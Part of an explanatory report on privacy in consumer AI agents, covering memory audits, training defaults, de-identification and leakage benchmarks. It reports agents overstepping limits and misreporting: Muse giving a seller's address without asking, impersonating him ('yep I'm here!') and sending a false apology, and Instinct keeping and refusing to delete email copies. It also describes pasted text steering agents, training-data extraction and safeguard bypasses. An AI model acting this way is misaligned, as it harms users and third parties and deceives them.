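Pasted text can lead agents to store more personal data. In another set of conversations, the invented users pasted an email or document that contained phrases like "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The agents often treated the phrase as an instruction to themselves. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude stored no identifiers in the ordinary conversations but stored half of them when users pasted text, including phone numbers and legal names. Replika, by contrast, stored fewer facts. An agent that reads a whole inbox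 will encounter many such phrases, because people often write "remember" to each other.

Deletion worked much better than doing nothing, but none of the five agents had a disclosure rate of zero across all the tests. Gemini revealed nothing in response to the specific questions in the table, but it revealed some facts in other conditions. After deletion, ChatGPT still disclosed a history of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which it is unlikely to have guessed. An agent might guess someone's gender or marital status correctly, though, so a rate as low as Claude's 0.6% is weaker evidence that anything survived. Gemini's results are also harder to interpret because its option to delete all memories was unavailable and the researchers had to follow Google's alternative instructions.

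The study has other limits, several of which Jarin and colleagues state. They tested only two invented users and no paid accounts, and companies may have changed their products since July. They used fairly basic prompts, so a more skilled attacker might get more out of the agents. They also did not study what users want, and some people share personal facts so that the agent will personalise its answers. The invented users shared dozens of intimate facts in a few weeks of chat. The percentages measure how much of that an agent kept, and it would keep less about a real person who shares less.

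### People who never signed up

Users can weigh the benefits of an agent's memory against the risks, but the people in their inboxes have no such choice and usually get none of the benefits. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points out that people who don't use Muse can't opt out of it, and that Meta's 3.9 billion users could all contribute to its memory of friends, family and contacts. That number is an upper limit, since Muse can only write about people it encounters through its own users. But someone with six friends on Muse might appear in six sets of notes, which might describe the same argument differently.

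In August 2026, OpenAI released an Apple Messages plugin for ChatGPT on the Mac that can search years of texts, summarise group chats, draft replies and send them. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the person who installs the plugin must approve it, but nobody else in the conversations has to agree. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that his contacts would never know he had let a third party into their conversations.

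Setup requires three broad macOS permissions. AppleScript lets one program control another, Accessibility lets a program read and operate what is on the screen, and Full Disk Access gives it access to files that macOS otherwise protects, including the Messages archive. With these permissions, the plugin reads messages on the Mac after Apple's software has decrypted them, so it does not need to break Apple's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message.

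Walsh compares this to spyware. Dave Richardson, the chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, finds the word "a little too strong", because spyware takes data without permission and this plugin is off until the user turns it on. Richardson still sees a "significant risk" to a channel that people have had good reason to treat as secure. His objection seems right for the user, but the user's permission matters less for the friend, who never gave any.

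OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default and reads messages only when a request specifically calls for them. It does not index the user's message history or upload it automatically. The ChatGPT desktop app also stores conversations on the computer, including any message text in them. Reading messages only on request differs from Muse's hourly updates. If the user never asks about a particular friend, the plugin should never read that friend's messages, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it writes a page about them.

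The protection gets weaker if the user chooses to store ChatGPT conversations in the cloud. Any message text in them then follows the same retention rules as the rest of the conversation and may stay until the user deletes it. OpenAI may also draw on it for the Memories it stores in the cloud. A friend's confession could go from an encrypted chat to a summary, then to a note on a company's servers. Walsh calls such a copy a possible "side door", because the authorities could ask OpenAI for something that Apple can't give them. Hackers and insiders would also have another copy to target.

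A search for "everything Priya said about her job" can collect eight years of a friend's remarks in seconds. Someone who screenshots a text or pastes it into a chatbot can also betray a confidence, but they have to pick out the message and decide to share it. Many uses of such a search are kind, such as finding the name of the restaurant Priya liked. A considerate user can limit the risk to friends by asking about single threads, keeping those chats out of the cloud and leaving the more private conversations alone.

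### Disconnected but not deleted

Users who change their minds about an agent will probably start by disconnecting their accounts, which protects them less than many expect. When someone connects Gmail to an agent, Google issues the agent a token, a digital key that lets it request messages. Disconnecting cancels the token but doesn't delete copies the agent has already made. Agents have practical reasons to make copies. For example, searching an index, which is a copy organised for quick lookup, can be faster than requesting the same emails from Google each time.

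In August 2026, Claire Vo, who founded the AI product company ChatPRD, disconnected Instinct from a Google account. Three hours later, Instinct sent Vo a summary of emails from the account. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes Vo's explanation that Instinct had been keeping copies of the emails "in its own records". According to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, the agent told Vo that it stored them in plain text for later searches. That last detail is less certain because language models can be wrong about the systems they run on.

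AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) classes the episode as the use of retained data, with no confirmed access to Gmail after the disconnection. It notes that the last email Instinct had stored predated the disconnection. Google's control appears to have worked, but Vo had no control over the copy Instinct kept.

Instinct's terms of service allowed the company to keep using such copies. Norton quotes the 2 September version: after a user disconnects a service, "we may still use the indexed Connected Service Input data" unless the user follows the instructions to request deletion. Norton sells a competing assistant, so it has an interest in making Instinct look bad, but the quoted wording is clear enough. Captain Compliance reports that early testers had also circulated screenshots of terms that gave Instinct a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce, modify and publish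 users' material. A licence that broad doesn't prove that Instinct would do all of those things, but it makes it hard for a user to know what a deletion request can achieve.

Asking the agent to delete the data did not always work either. The product designer Peter Yang reported that Instinct refused to delete Yang's Gmail records, and later that the team had added a tool to the settings for deleting external data. Instinct's chief executive, Noah Shinn, told The Wall Street Journal that the team was working on users' security concerns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026). The new tool is better evidence of a response than Shinn's statement because it addresses the problem Vo and Yang described.

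Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, days after Vo's report, still treats disconnection and deletion as separate steps. Users can revoke access to their Google data in the settings or by telling the agent. They can also request deletion of the data Instinct has already collected, for example by deleting their whole account. It would be simpler to ask users, when they disconnect, whether they also want to delete the emails Instinct has copied. Users who only want to pause the connection could say no and keep the index.

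Until agents work that way, a user who wants to leave should delete the stored data first, then the chats and saved memories, and disconnect the account before the agent can copy anything new. The user can then ask the agent about something that only an old email contained, such as the name of a former landlord. In the audit, specific questions like this revealed much more than "What do you remember about me?" did. A correct answer would prove that a copy survived, but one could still exist even if the agent answered wrongly.

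## What does it mean that training on agent interactions is on by default?

Many AI companies train their models on records of how people use their products unless the user finds a setting and switches it off. Meta does this with Muse. The setting matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's records can contain text from its user's mailbox, calendar and bank. Someone who deletes every email and note an agent has stored may still have contributed to the company's next model.

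### Opt-in, opt-out and "default opt-in"

When training on agent interactions is on by default, the company enrols every user, and anyone who doesn't want to take part has to opt out. Under true opt-in, the company doesn't train on a user's interactions until that user agrees. Some people call opt-out "default opt-in". *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, uses that phrase for settings that providers have already switched on. "On by default" is clearer, because these users have made no choice about training beyond accepting the terms of service.

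By September 2025, every major provider that Mireshghallah and Li examined had turned training on by default for consumers, while letting them opt out. Anthropic was the last to do so. Its earlier policy ruled out training on chats unless a user had explicitly reported the material to the company. It then gave users until 28 September to opt out, and for those who didn't, it also extended storage of their chats from 30 days to five years.

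In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman, Capstick and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found the same pattern. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in their training data. The team also found that the policies often left out essential details, and companies may do less than their policies allow.

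The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (April 2026) still described tools as moving from opt-in to training by default, and Meta chose that default for Muse in September. The bigger change is that an agent fetches much of its data itself, whereas the Stanford team studied chats and the files people uploaded to them.

### What Muse's setting covers

The option called "Help improve our AI models" is on by default in Muse's standard virtual machine, according to GeekRadar's description of Meta's help guide. Users can switch it off in the settings, under "Data controls". Reports on Muse can seem to conflict because some describe the default and others describe the opt-out. Axios reported at launch that Meta could use queries to its models by default, while Meta's own announcement said only that people could opt out.

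The scope of the setting is harder to establish. Paul Walsh, the security expert who objected to ChatGPT's Messages plugin, gives the broadest description in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026). He writes that Meta collects conversations, the agent's actions and interactions between software components, and that Meta says it removes identifying information before training. Walsh urges readers to assume the worst of Meta, but here he is summarising Meta's own technical account. If his summary is accurate, the training data could include much more than what users type.

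GeekRadar reports that when Meta later announced the EU launch, it said it does not train on interactions that contain private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages. If this applies to whole conversations, most errands that involve an inbox would not be used for training. Meta made no such promise in its US launch announcement. It may follow the same rule everywhere, but American users have less assurance that it does.

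The wording is also stronger than an older promise. On a form for objecting to AI training, Meta said it did not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. A user shares messages with the AI whenever an agent reads them, so that exception could have covered a whole connected mailbox.

It's unclear whether Meta's exclusion of private messages covers data from other connectors. A calendar entry, bank transaction or health app reading isn't a private message in the ordinary sense, though "Dad's chemo, Tuesday" reveals the same thing in a calendar as in an email. It's also unclear whether the exclusion covers the agent's notes. Suppose Muse reads an email about a redundancy, writes "user losing job in March" in its memory, and mentions this a month later in a chat about holidays. Meta hasn't explained whether that chat contains a private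 message. For EU users, Meta has ruled out training on emails and direct messages themselves, but hasn't clearly ruled out training on what the agent learns from them or on most other connected data.

### From an errand to a training example

Suppose a user types "Find the plumber's quote and accept it if it's under £400." A chatbot's record would hold that sentence and a reply saying it can't see the quote. An agent's record would include its mailbox search and the three emails it found: the quote, another email from the plumber's office, and one from the user's sister, who recommended the plumber and mentioned that she has been living alone since her separation. The record might also include a screenshot of the plumber's booking page with the user's address and phone number filled in, followed by the agent's draft reply and the user's approval.

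The user wrote one sentence of this, and most of the rest came from people who weren't using the agent. Chatbots also receive other people's words when users paste them in. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak, More and colleagues, 2024) examined real ChatGPT conversations and found personally identifiable information in 48% of those about translation and 16% of those about editing code. But someone who pastes in a letter has it in front of them, while the plumber's customer may not remember what the sister wrote.

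Before the record can become training data, it is sent from the user's machine to the company's storage. Software can then drop records from users who have opted out, along with any excluded types of data. Developers usually want only a fraction of the remaining records, such as those of failed errands or of kinds of task that are rare in the model's training data. Further software searches for names, phone numbers and other identifiers, and removes or replaces those it finds. Screenshots need an extra step, because the software has to find the text in an image before covering it up.

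People may then review some of the records. Whoever grades the plumber errand has to know whether the agent picked the right quote, and the surest way to find out is to read the emails. Meta says that "trained reviewers" help it train models on the images and voice transcripts that users of its Quest headsets send to Meta AI. In its Quest privacy notice, Meta gives the example of a reviewer checking whether the headset played the next song when asked. Meta's use of human reviewers for Quest doesn't establish that people read Muse records, though Walsh notes that Meta admits it can access data on Muse's standard machines.

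Training itself adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In one common method, supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a record and adjusts the weights to make chosen parts of it more likely. If the record consists of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training tries to reduce this quantity:

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The developer sets the mask, mₜ, to 1 for text the model should learn to produce and to 0 for text it should only read. Developers often set it to 0 for tool results, in which case the model would learn to write the reply to the plumber but not the sister's email. But if the agent had summarised her email in its own words, the summary would normally count as text to learn. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks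 and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed, so a company could turn the plumber errand into a practice task with invented emails.

These choices greatly affect privacy, and Meta has published little about how it makes them for Muse. Public information covers the default, broad categories of data, the removal of identifiers and the EU exclusion. It doesn't cover how Meta selects records, whether tool results stay in them, how many identifiers its software misses, or which parts of a record the model learns to produce.

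Feedback buttons can make a record available for training even after a user has opted out. Mireshghallah and Li quote an OpenAI policy under which rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allowed training on "the entire conversation". At the time, Anthropic kept such conversations for up to ten years and Google for up to three. If an agent's maker had the same rule, a user who gave the plumber errand a thumbs-up could make the sister's email available for training. An agent could easily avoid this by asking whether to include the errand's emails with the rating.

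### Removing names doesn't always hide people

De-identification works better on information with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, than on descriptions. Suppose the sister wrote, "I've been alone in the lighthouse cottage since Mark left, but the school has been kind about giving its head teacher some time off." Software might remove Mark's name but leave the rest, and anyone in her village could identify her from it.

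Until recently, identifying a stranger from clues like these took hours of searching. Language models have greatly reduced that effort. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on interviews about AI that Anthropic had released with identifying details removed. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, and in some cases identified the person interviewed.

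Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried the same thing at scale. In one experiment, they took accounts on the discussion site Hacker News whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details and had language models find the matching profiles. The models extracted clues from the posts, searched for likely candidates and compared them. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches.

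Neither experiment used an agent's records. Scientists describing their research leave unusually good clues to their identity, and the Hacker News users had chosen to be findable elsewhere. Companies don't publish agent records, so an attacker would have to steal them or work for the company. But these records can contain clues that are just as specific, including appointments, purchases and family events. De-identification still protects people from a reviewer who would recognise a name and from simple searches of a stolen file, but it gives much weaker protection against someone who has a language model and is motivated to identify them.

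### What a trained model can repeat

A model can also memorise part of a record it is trained on, and someone who uses the model later can extract that text. Carlini and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021) generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorised against the training data. They found 604 memorised passages, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document.

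*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack on a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

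OpenAI blocked that trick, but newer models still memorise. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues got round the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had it reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. A novel that appears all over the internet is a very different case from a single email. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues found that models memorise more when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when an attacker can supply more of the preceding text.

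A model probably won't memorise the sister's remark about her separation, because it appears only once. The user's home address is at greater risk, since an agent may enter it in hundreds of forms over a year. Removing duplicate records wouldn't help, because the address would appear in a different errand each time. De-identification software should catch most addresses, since they have a recognisable form. Memorisation is therefore most likely for details that recur often and that the software misses, such as an unusual nickname or the name of a small family business.

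None of these experiments tested a model trained on agents' records, so the risk to Muse users is an inference. A stranger would also need to know what to ask for, so someone who knows the user and can supply the beginning of a distinctive sentence has a better chance of extracting their data than someone trying random prompts.

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have concentrated too much on this risk. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published between 2016 and 2025, and found 92% dealt with memorisation or with protecting chats through cryptography. Less than 8% covered leaks through agents, inferences about people and the gathering of scattered facts. Training by default also creates risks beyond memorisation, because a company that trains on conversations has to keep copies of them, and a thief, an employee or a court can read those copies without extracting anything from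 the model.

### Why deleting a record may not reach the model

GeekRadar reports that when a user switches off Muse's training setting, the change also applies to earlier interactions, but only for future development. Suppose someone starts using Muse in September, Meta finishes training a model on September's records in November, and the user opts out in December. Meta should leave that user's records out of its next model, but the November model stays as it is.

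Training on each record slightly changes a huge number of the model's weights, and later records change the same weights again, so a user's data isn't stored in one place. To remove one person's influence completely, the company would have to go back to a version from before that person's data and repeat the later training without it. Machine unlearning methods take less computation because they adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. They can stop a model from producing a particular fact, but it is hard to prove that no other prompt would bring it back.

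Mireshghallah and Li give the example of Elon Musk's X, which trained its Grok models on users' data. European regulators made X delete data it had illegally processed between May and August 2024. This helped only European users, and data already used to train Grok could not be removed from the models.

Deletion can also fail before training begins. Once human reviewers have seen a Gemini conversation, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their Gemini activity. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including those users had deleted, for a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. Users could do nothing about the order, which ended that autumn.

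For most people, a few errands probably have little influence on a finished model, and the stored copies are the greater concern. The timing of an opt-out still matters, because switching the setting off a year after connecting an inbox prevents only what has not happened yet. Switching it off beforehand prevents everything described above, provided Meta keeps its word.

### The lessons Muse agents share

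Muse also learns from its users in a way that may not involve training a model. According to Time, its instructions include the sentence "Muse agents across many VMs teach each other through shared lessons". Agents remove identifying details from these lessons before passing them on.

Meta's spokesperson gave Time a different account, saying that the lessons are de-identified and used to improve the overall product "rather than being shared directly between individual VMs". Both accounts can be true if Meta collects the lessons, combines them and sends the results to every agent. In that case, what one user's agent learns can affect how another user's agent behaves, even though the two never contact each other.

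Many lessons would be harmless. For example, an agent might report that an airline's website rejects passport numbers typed with a space. If Meta adds such a lesson to the agents' instructions, it can delete the lesson later, which is much easier than removing something from a model's weights.

Other lessons, such as those about when nudges are most persuasive, could be more troubling even with all identifiers removed. For example, data from thousands of agents might show that people waiting for medical results are more likely to accept suggestions late at night. An agent could use that lesson, which identifies nobody, to comfort every user in that position or to sell them something. De-identification protects the people whose data produced the lesson, but it doesn't limit how the company later uses the lesson to influence users.

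The agent, a language model, also decides which details are identifying and removes them itself. It will sometimes miss one, as the lighthouse cottage shows, and few users will ever compare a lesson with the conversation it came from. Meta's public statements don't make clear whether switching off "Help improve our AI models" also stops the lessons. A user would reasonably expect it to, since Meta describes both as ways to improve its products.

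### How much the default decides

The default is likely to matter even though anyone can change it, because evidence from other contexts suggests that most people will keep whatever they are given.

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who took an online health survey whether they could be told about future surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, 48% agreed, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies and found that defaults changed decisions by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a large effect for such a small intervention. The effect varied considerably between studies.

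Suppose an agent has 4 million users, about as many as Time reported for Muse in October, and one in ten of them changes the training setting, whether it starts on or off.

| Default | People who change it | People enrolled in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on | 0.4 million leave | 3.6 million |
| Training off | 0.4 million join | 0.4 million |

The gap of 3.2 million is made up entirely of people who would do nothing under either default. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the true rate could differ between the two defaults. At the rates from the health survey, 3.8 million people would be enrolled if training were on by default and 1.9 million if it were off. But everyone who took that survey saw the question. Muse users have to open the settings to find the training option, so fewer of them are likely to change it.

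A user who leaves training on may be happy to help improve Muse, may never have heard of the setting, or may have meant to change it and forgotten. Asking every user to choose, with neither answer selected in advance, would show what they want. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) tested this approach with organ donation. In its online experiment, 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default, so the opt-in rate greatly understated how many were willing.

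In other cases, most people refuse when asked. Since 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. A year later, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed it. People might be more willing to help improve an agent than to be tracked for advertising, but less willing than they are to help save lives. Meta could find out by asking Muse's users during setup, when it already asks about their accounts and payment card.

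### Would true opt-in give developers what they need?

Developers have good reasons to want records of real use. People ask for things that no test designer would think of, and agents fail in ways that are hard to predict. Meta says its training datasets help its models produce accurate, relevant and safe material for users. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse, the agent that gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger, also suggested to a buyer of a different item that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. A developer that could study many tasks like this would have a better chance of teaching the agent to respect limits, and a more careful agent would also disclose less by mistake.

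Training on users' requests has improved models before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained partly on its customers' requests. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Everyone who used the later products benefited, including people who had contributed no data. Developers can fairly argue that if too few users volunteer their data, all users get a worse agent.

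The same study suggests that training may not need very many interactions. Its reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 customer requests. Today's agents need more varied data than that, but a popular product can collect it quickly. Suppose each user in the hypothetical case gives the agent ten errands a week, and a particular failure happens once in 10,000 errands. The 400,000 volunteers would produce about 400 examples of it a week. Enrolling 3.6 million people would produce 3,600, more than developers would need to recognise the problem. The larger group has an advantage for very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million errands would appear about once every two and a half weeks among the volunteers, compared with three or four times a week among the 3.6 million.

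People will also volunteer conversations in large numbers. Zhao, Ren, Hessel and colleagues (2024) collected the million conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. But Mireshghallah and Li point out that many WildChat users could not afford a paid service or get one where they lived, so some may have agreed because they had little alternative.

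Developers' best argument against opt-in is that volunteers may differ from other users. They might be younger, more technical and less likely to be dealing with a divorce or an illness. An agent trained mainly on their interactions could then work less well for people in difficult situations, who may need it most. Opt-out has a similar problem, because the people who leave are likely to be those with the most to hide or the most interest in privacy, but it excludes far fewer people. Developers could reduce the bias under opt-in by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, paying a varied panel of testers, or creating fictional inboxes for the most sensitive situations.

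Companies could also ask for permission one errand at a time. After Muse undercut Robb's price, for example, it could have asked to send Meta the negotiation so the company could fix the mistake, and shown him what it would send, with the buyer's details removed. Someone who would refuse to share every conversation might well agree to that. Meta would get fewer records, but each would contain a failure that a user had already identified. Meta would still need tests or a standing group of volunteers to find the mistakes that users don't notice.

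On this evidence, true opt-in would probably give developers most of what they need, though they would do somewhat worse on rare cases and would have to work to recruit a representative group. It would not solve the problem of the sister's email, because the plumber's customer can volunteer only their own words. Leaving other people's messages out of training, as Meta has already promised to do in Europe, would protect her whichever default a company chooses.

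## If an agent does its job well, why is privacy still a problem?

Knowing that an agent finished an errand tells a user very little about what it disclosed along the way. Reviews of consumer agents mostly report whether the errand got done. For example, Eli Tan's Muse got through to the dental insurer, and Casey Newton's dot found the lease. After a few successes like these, a user may reasonably feel that the agent has earned more trust, even though they still know little about what it disclosed.

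### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises.

1. Whether a task succeeded depends on its outcome, such as a booked table or a sold keyboard.
2. Whether the agent respected privacy depends on which information moved, who received it and for what purpose.
3. An agent can often reach the same outcome through different flows of information, including some that the user would reject.

It follows that a successful outcome doesn't show that the agent respected privacy.

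Suppose a user asks an agent to tell their manager that they will be away on Tuesday afternoon. The agent could write "I'll be out from two on Tuesday" or "I'm taking Dad to chemotherapy at two on Tuesday". Either message would pass a test that checks only whether the user gets the afternoon off, but the second also reveals the father's medical treatment.

The second premise comes from contextual integrity. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which the sender shares it. The two messages have the same sender and recipient, but the second adds a health detail about someone else.

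The third premise has exceptions. If an airline requires a passport number, the agent can't make the booking without disclosing it.

Someone might object to the first premise, because a human assistant who told the manager about the chemotherapy would have done the job badly. That is a sensible definition of a good job, but it means nobody can tell that an agent did well from the free afternoon alone, without also reading the message. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise treat unreliable performance and privacy as separate problems for regulators.

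The conclusion is modest. It leaves open how often successful agents leak, which only experiments can establish.

### Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026, Robb let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing as an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, gives the buyer's side. A man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was available and immediately got the reply "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him Robb's address.

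Several hours later, Usman arrived at the apartment building with his wife and daughter and texted to say so. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", but Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent an apology claiming that Robb had "got tied up". Usman had thought all along that he was talking to Robb.

Robb's "always allow" permission covered sharing his address with buyers, but he told the Guardian that he had entered it as the pickup location and had never given Muse permission to share it. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb had expected Muse to check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. Meta says Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

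Muse also did the job badly, so this case is not an example of an agent that performed well and still leaked. Usman went home without the keyboard, and Robb says Muse accepted lowball offers. It also went $100 below his minimum price on another item, an error Meta acknowledged.

If Robb had been at home, he would have answered the door, Usman would have left with the keyboard, and Muse would have completed its task. But Muse would still have given a stranger Robb's address without asking him. The pricing mistake, by contrast, could have cost Robb $100 without revealing anything private.

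The recipient and the type of information were both normal for a pickup sale. The problem was that Muse did not ask first, which Robb thought he had required. Asking would have taken one message and slowed the sale. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he would consider using it again.

### Phia's copies of web pages

Phia is a shopping tool whose browser extension compares prices. Phoebe Gates and Sophia Kianni launched it in April 2025, and it soon had hundreds of thousands of users across the extension and an app. Maahir Sharma, a software engineer in Dublin, tested the extension on Amazon and saw it send product details to Phia's servers, which he more or less expected. He also noticed it sending data while he was checking Gmail.

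In *Phia, a popular AI shopping agent founded by Bill Gates’ daughter*, Nolan (2025) reports that Phia's extension was copying and uploading the full contents of every page its users opened. Sharma found that this included pages from his account at Revolut, a digital bank, and three independent researchers replicated his findings. Phia's privacy policy, however, said that it collected limited technical data from "retail sites".

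Phia replied that it had logged page contents only to identify shopping sites and discover new retailers. It said the logging was anonymous and aggregate, and that it had never stored the data. It also pointed out that Chrome users had to accept a notice that the extension could "read and change all your data on all websites".

This reply is partly reasonable, because a tool that appears only on shopping sites has to recognise them, and the notice did describe very broad access. But asking for permission to read a page doesn't tell users that a company will upload a copy of it. The extension could have identified shopping sites on the user's own computer by looking for a price and a "buy" button. The upload function was called "logCompleteHTMLtoGCS", and GCS commonly stands for Google Cloud Storage. The name doesn't prove that Phia kept the copies, but it makes the company's denial harder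 to accept without evidence.

Phia removed the upload feature after Sharma contacted the company, but didn't tell its users. The extension kept running without it, so comparing prices evidently did not require copies of people's bank pages. A newer version logged only web addresses, which can still contain search terms or customer numbers. Users also logged in with a Google or Apple account, and Nick Nikiforakis, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, said this would let Phia link a browsing history to a real person.

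Robb found out about Muse's mistake because a buyer turned up. A Phia user would have seen only the prices, and better prices would have given them less reason to look further.

### Scoring usefulness and leakage together

Two cases can show that an agent may complete its task and still fail to protect privacy, but not how often this happens. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, that score each agent separately on usefulness and leakage. Here, a leak means passing on a sensitive detail that the task doesn't need or that the recipient shouldn't have.

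In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate. Each task came with an invented chat, email or note that mixed useful information with private details. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code but also mentioned the absence in its public comment.

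Agents leaked most when they had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An email gives an agent more room to add things than a booking form does.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether sharing each detail would be acceptable, and concluded that such questions make models look more private than they are. Their comparison seems to contain a mistake, because the privacy scores it lists for the agents are identical to the success rates in the main results. GPT-4o gave the private answer 91.5% of the time but, according to the privacy scores in the main results, avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. By the same measure, both Llama models protected privacy better than their answers suggested. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor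 guide to its behavior, and can make it look either more or less private than it is.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that remember their users. The models had about 147 personal facts about each of ten invented people and wrote messages on their behalf, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. In one message about a lease, a model told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

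They counted a fact as leaked if a model ever revealed it in the wrong message, which shows how small risks add up. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact each time, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches about 64% after 50 attempts. In the experiment, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the total rose to 25.1%.

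Three benchmarks from 2026 extend this work to newer models and longer tasks. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) placed facts the agent should share and facts it should withhold in a workspace of six personal apps. Staab and colleagues built sequences of about six errands, with new emails and appointments arriving between errands. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents across 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and PayPal.

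| Benchmark | What the agents did | Usefulness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 web tasks, six models | 33–48% of tasks completed | 10–46% of tasks |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Messages for ten invented people, eight models | 44–59% of necessary facts shared | 15–69% of facts, over five runs |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 scenarios, 15 agents | 44–97% of scenarios | 14–98% of scenarios |
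| Staab and colleagues | 5,873 errands in 986 sequences, six models | average score of 0.85–0.97 out of 1 | 11–32% of errands |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks, 12 agents | 94–99% of tasks completed | 33–94% of tasks |

The rows count different things, so a higher number doesn't mean agents got worse. Within each row, though, useful agents often leaked data. Staab and colleagues found that 86–92% of leaks happened on errands where the agent achieved its goal. These agents succeeded at most errands, so we would expect roughly this figure if leaking and succeeding were unrelated, and it doesn't show that success causes leaks. If the two are unrelated, a user can infer almost nothing about whether an errand leaked data from the fact that it succeeded.

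Leaks also accumulated over a sequence of errands. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 83.4% of individual errands without a leak, but 37.8% of whole sequences. If leaks were independent, it would get through six errands in a row without one about 34% of the time.

These percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user's agent leaks personal data. The people and documents were fictional, language models did much of the scoring, and several of the benchmarks were designed to be difficult. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. Goel and Gurevych advise using their results to compare agents rather than to predict real-world rates. None of the five studies tested Muse, dots or Instinct.

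OpenClaw, the agent that users host themselves, appears in two of the studies. In a small pilot by Staab and colleagues, it leaked private information on 87 of 240 errands and still completed the user's task in 67 of those. In one case, it told a food bank coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction.

### Do stronger models leak less?

Some do. These are six of the 12 combinations of model and agent software that Guo and colleagues tested.

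| Model and software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
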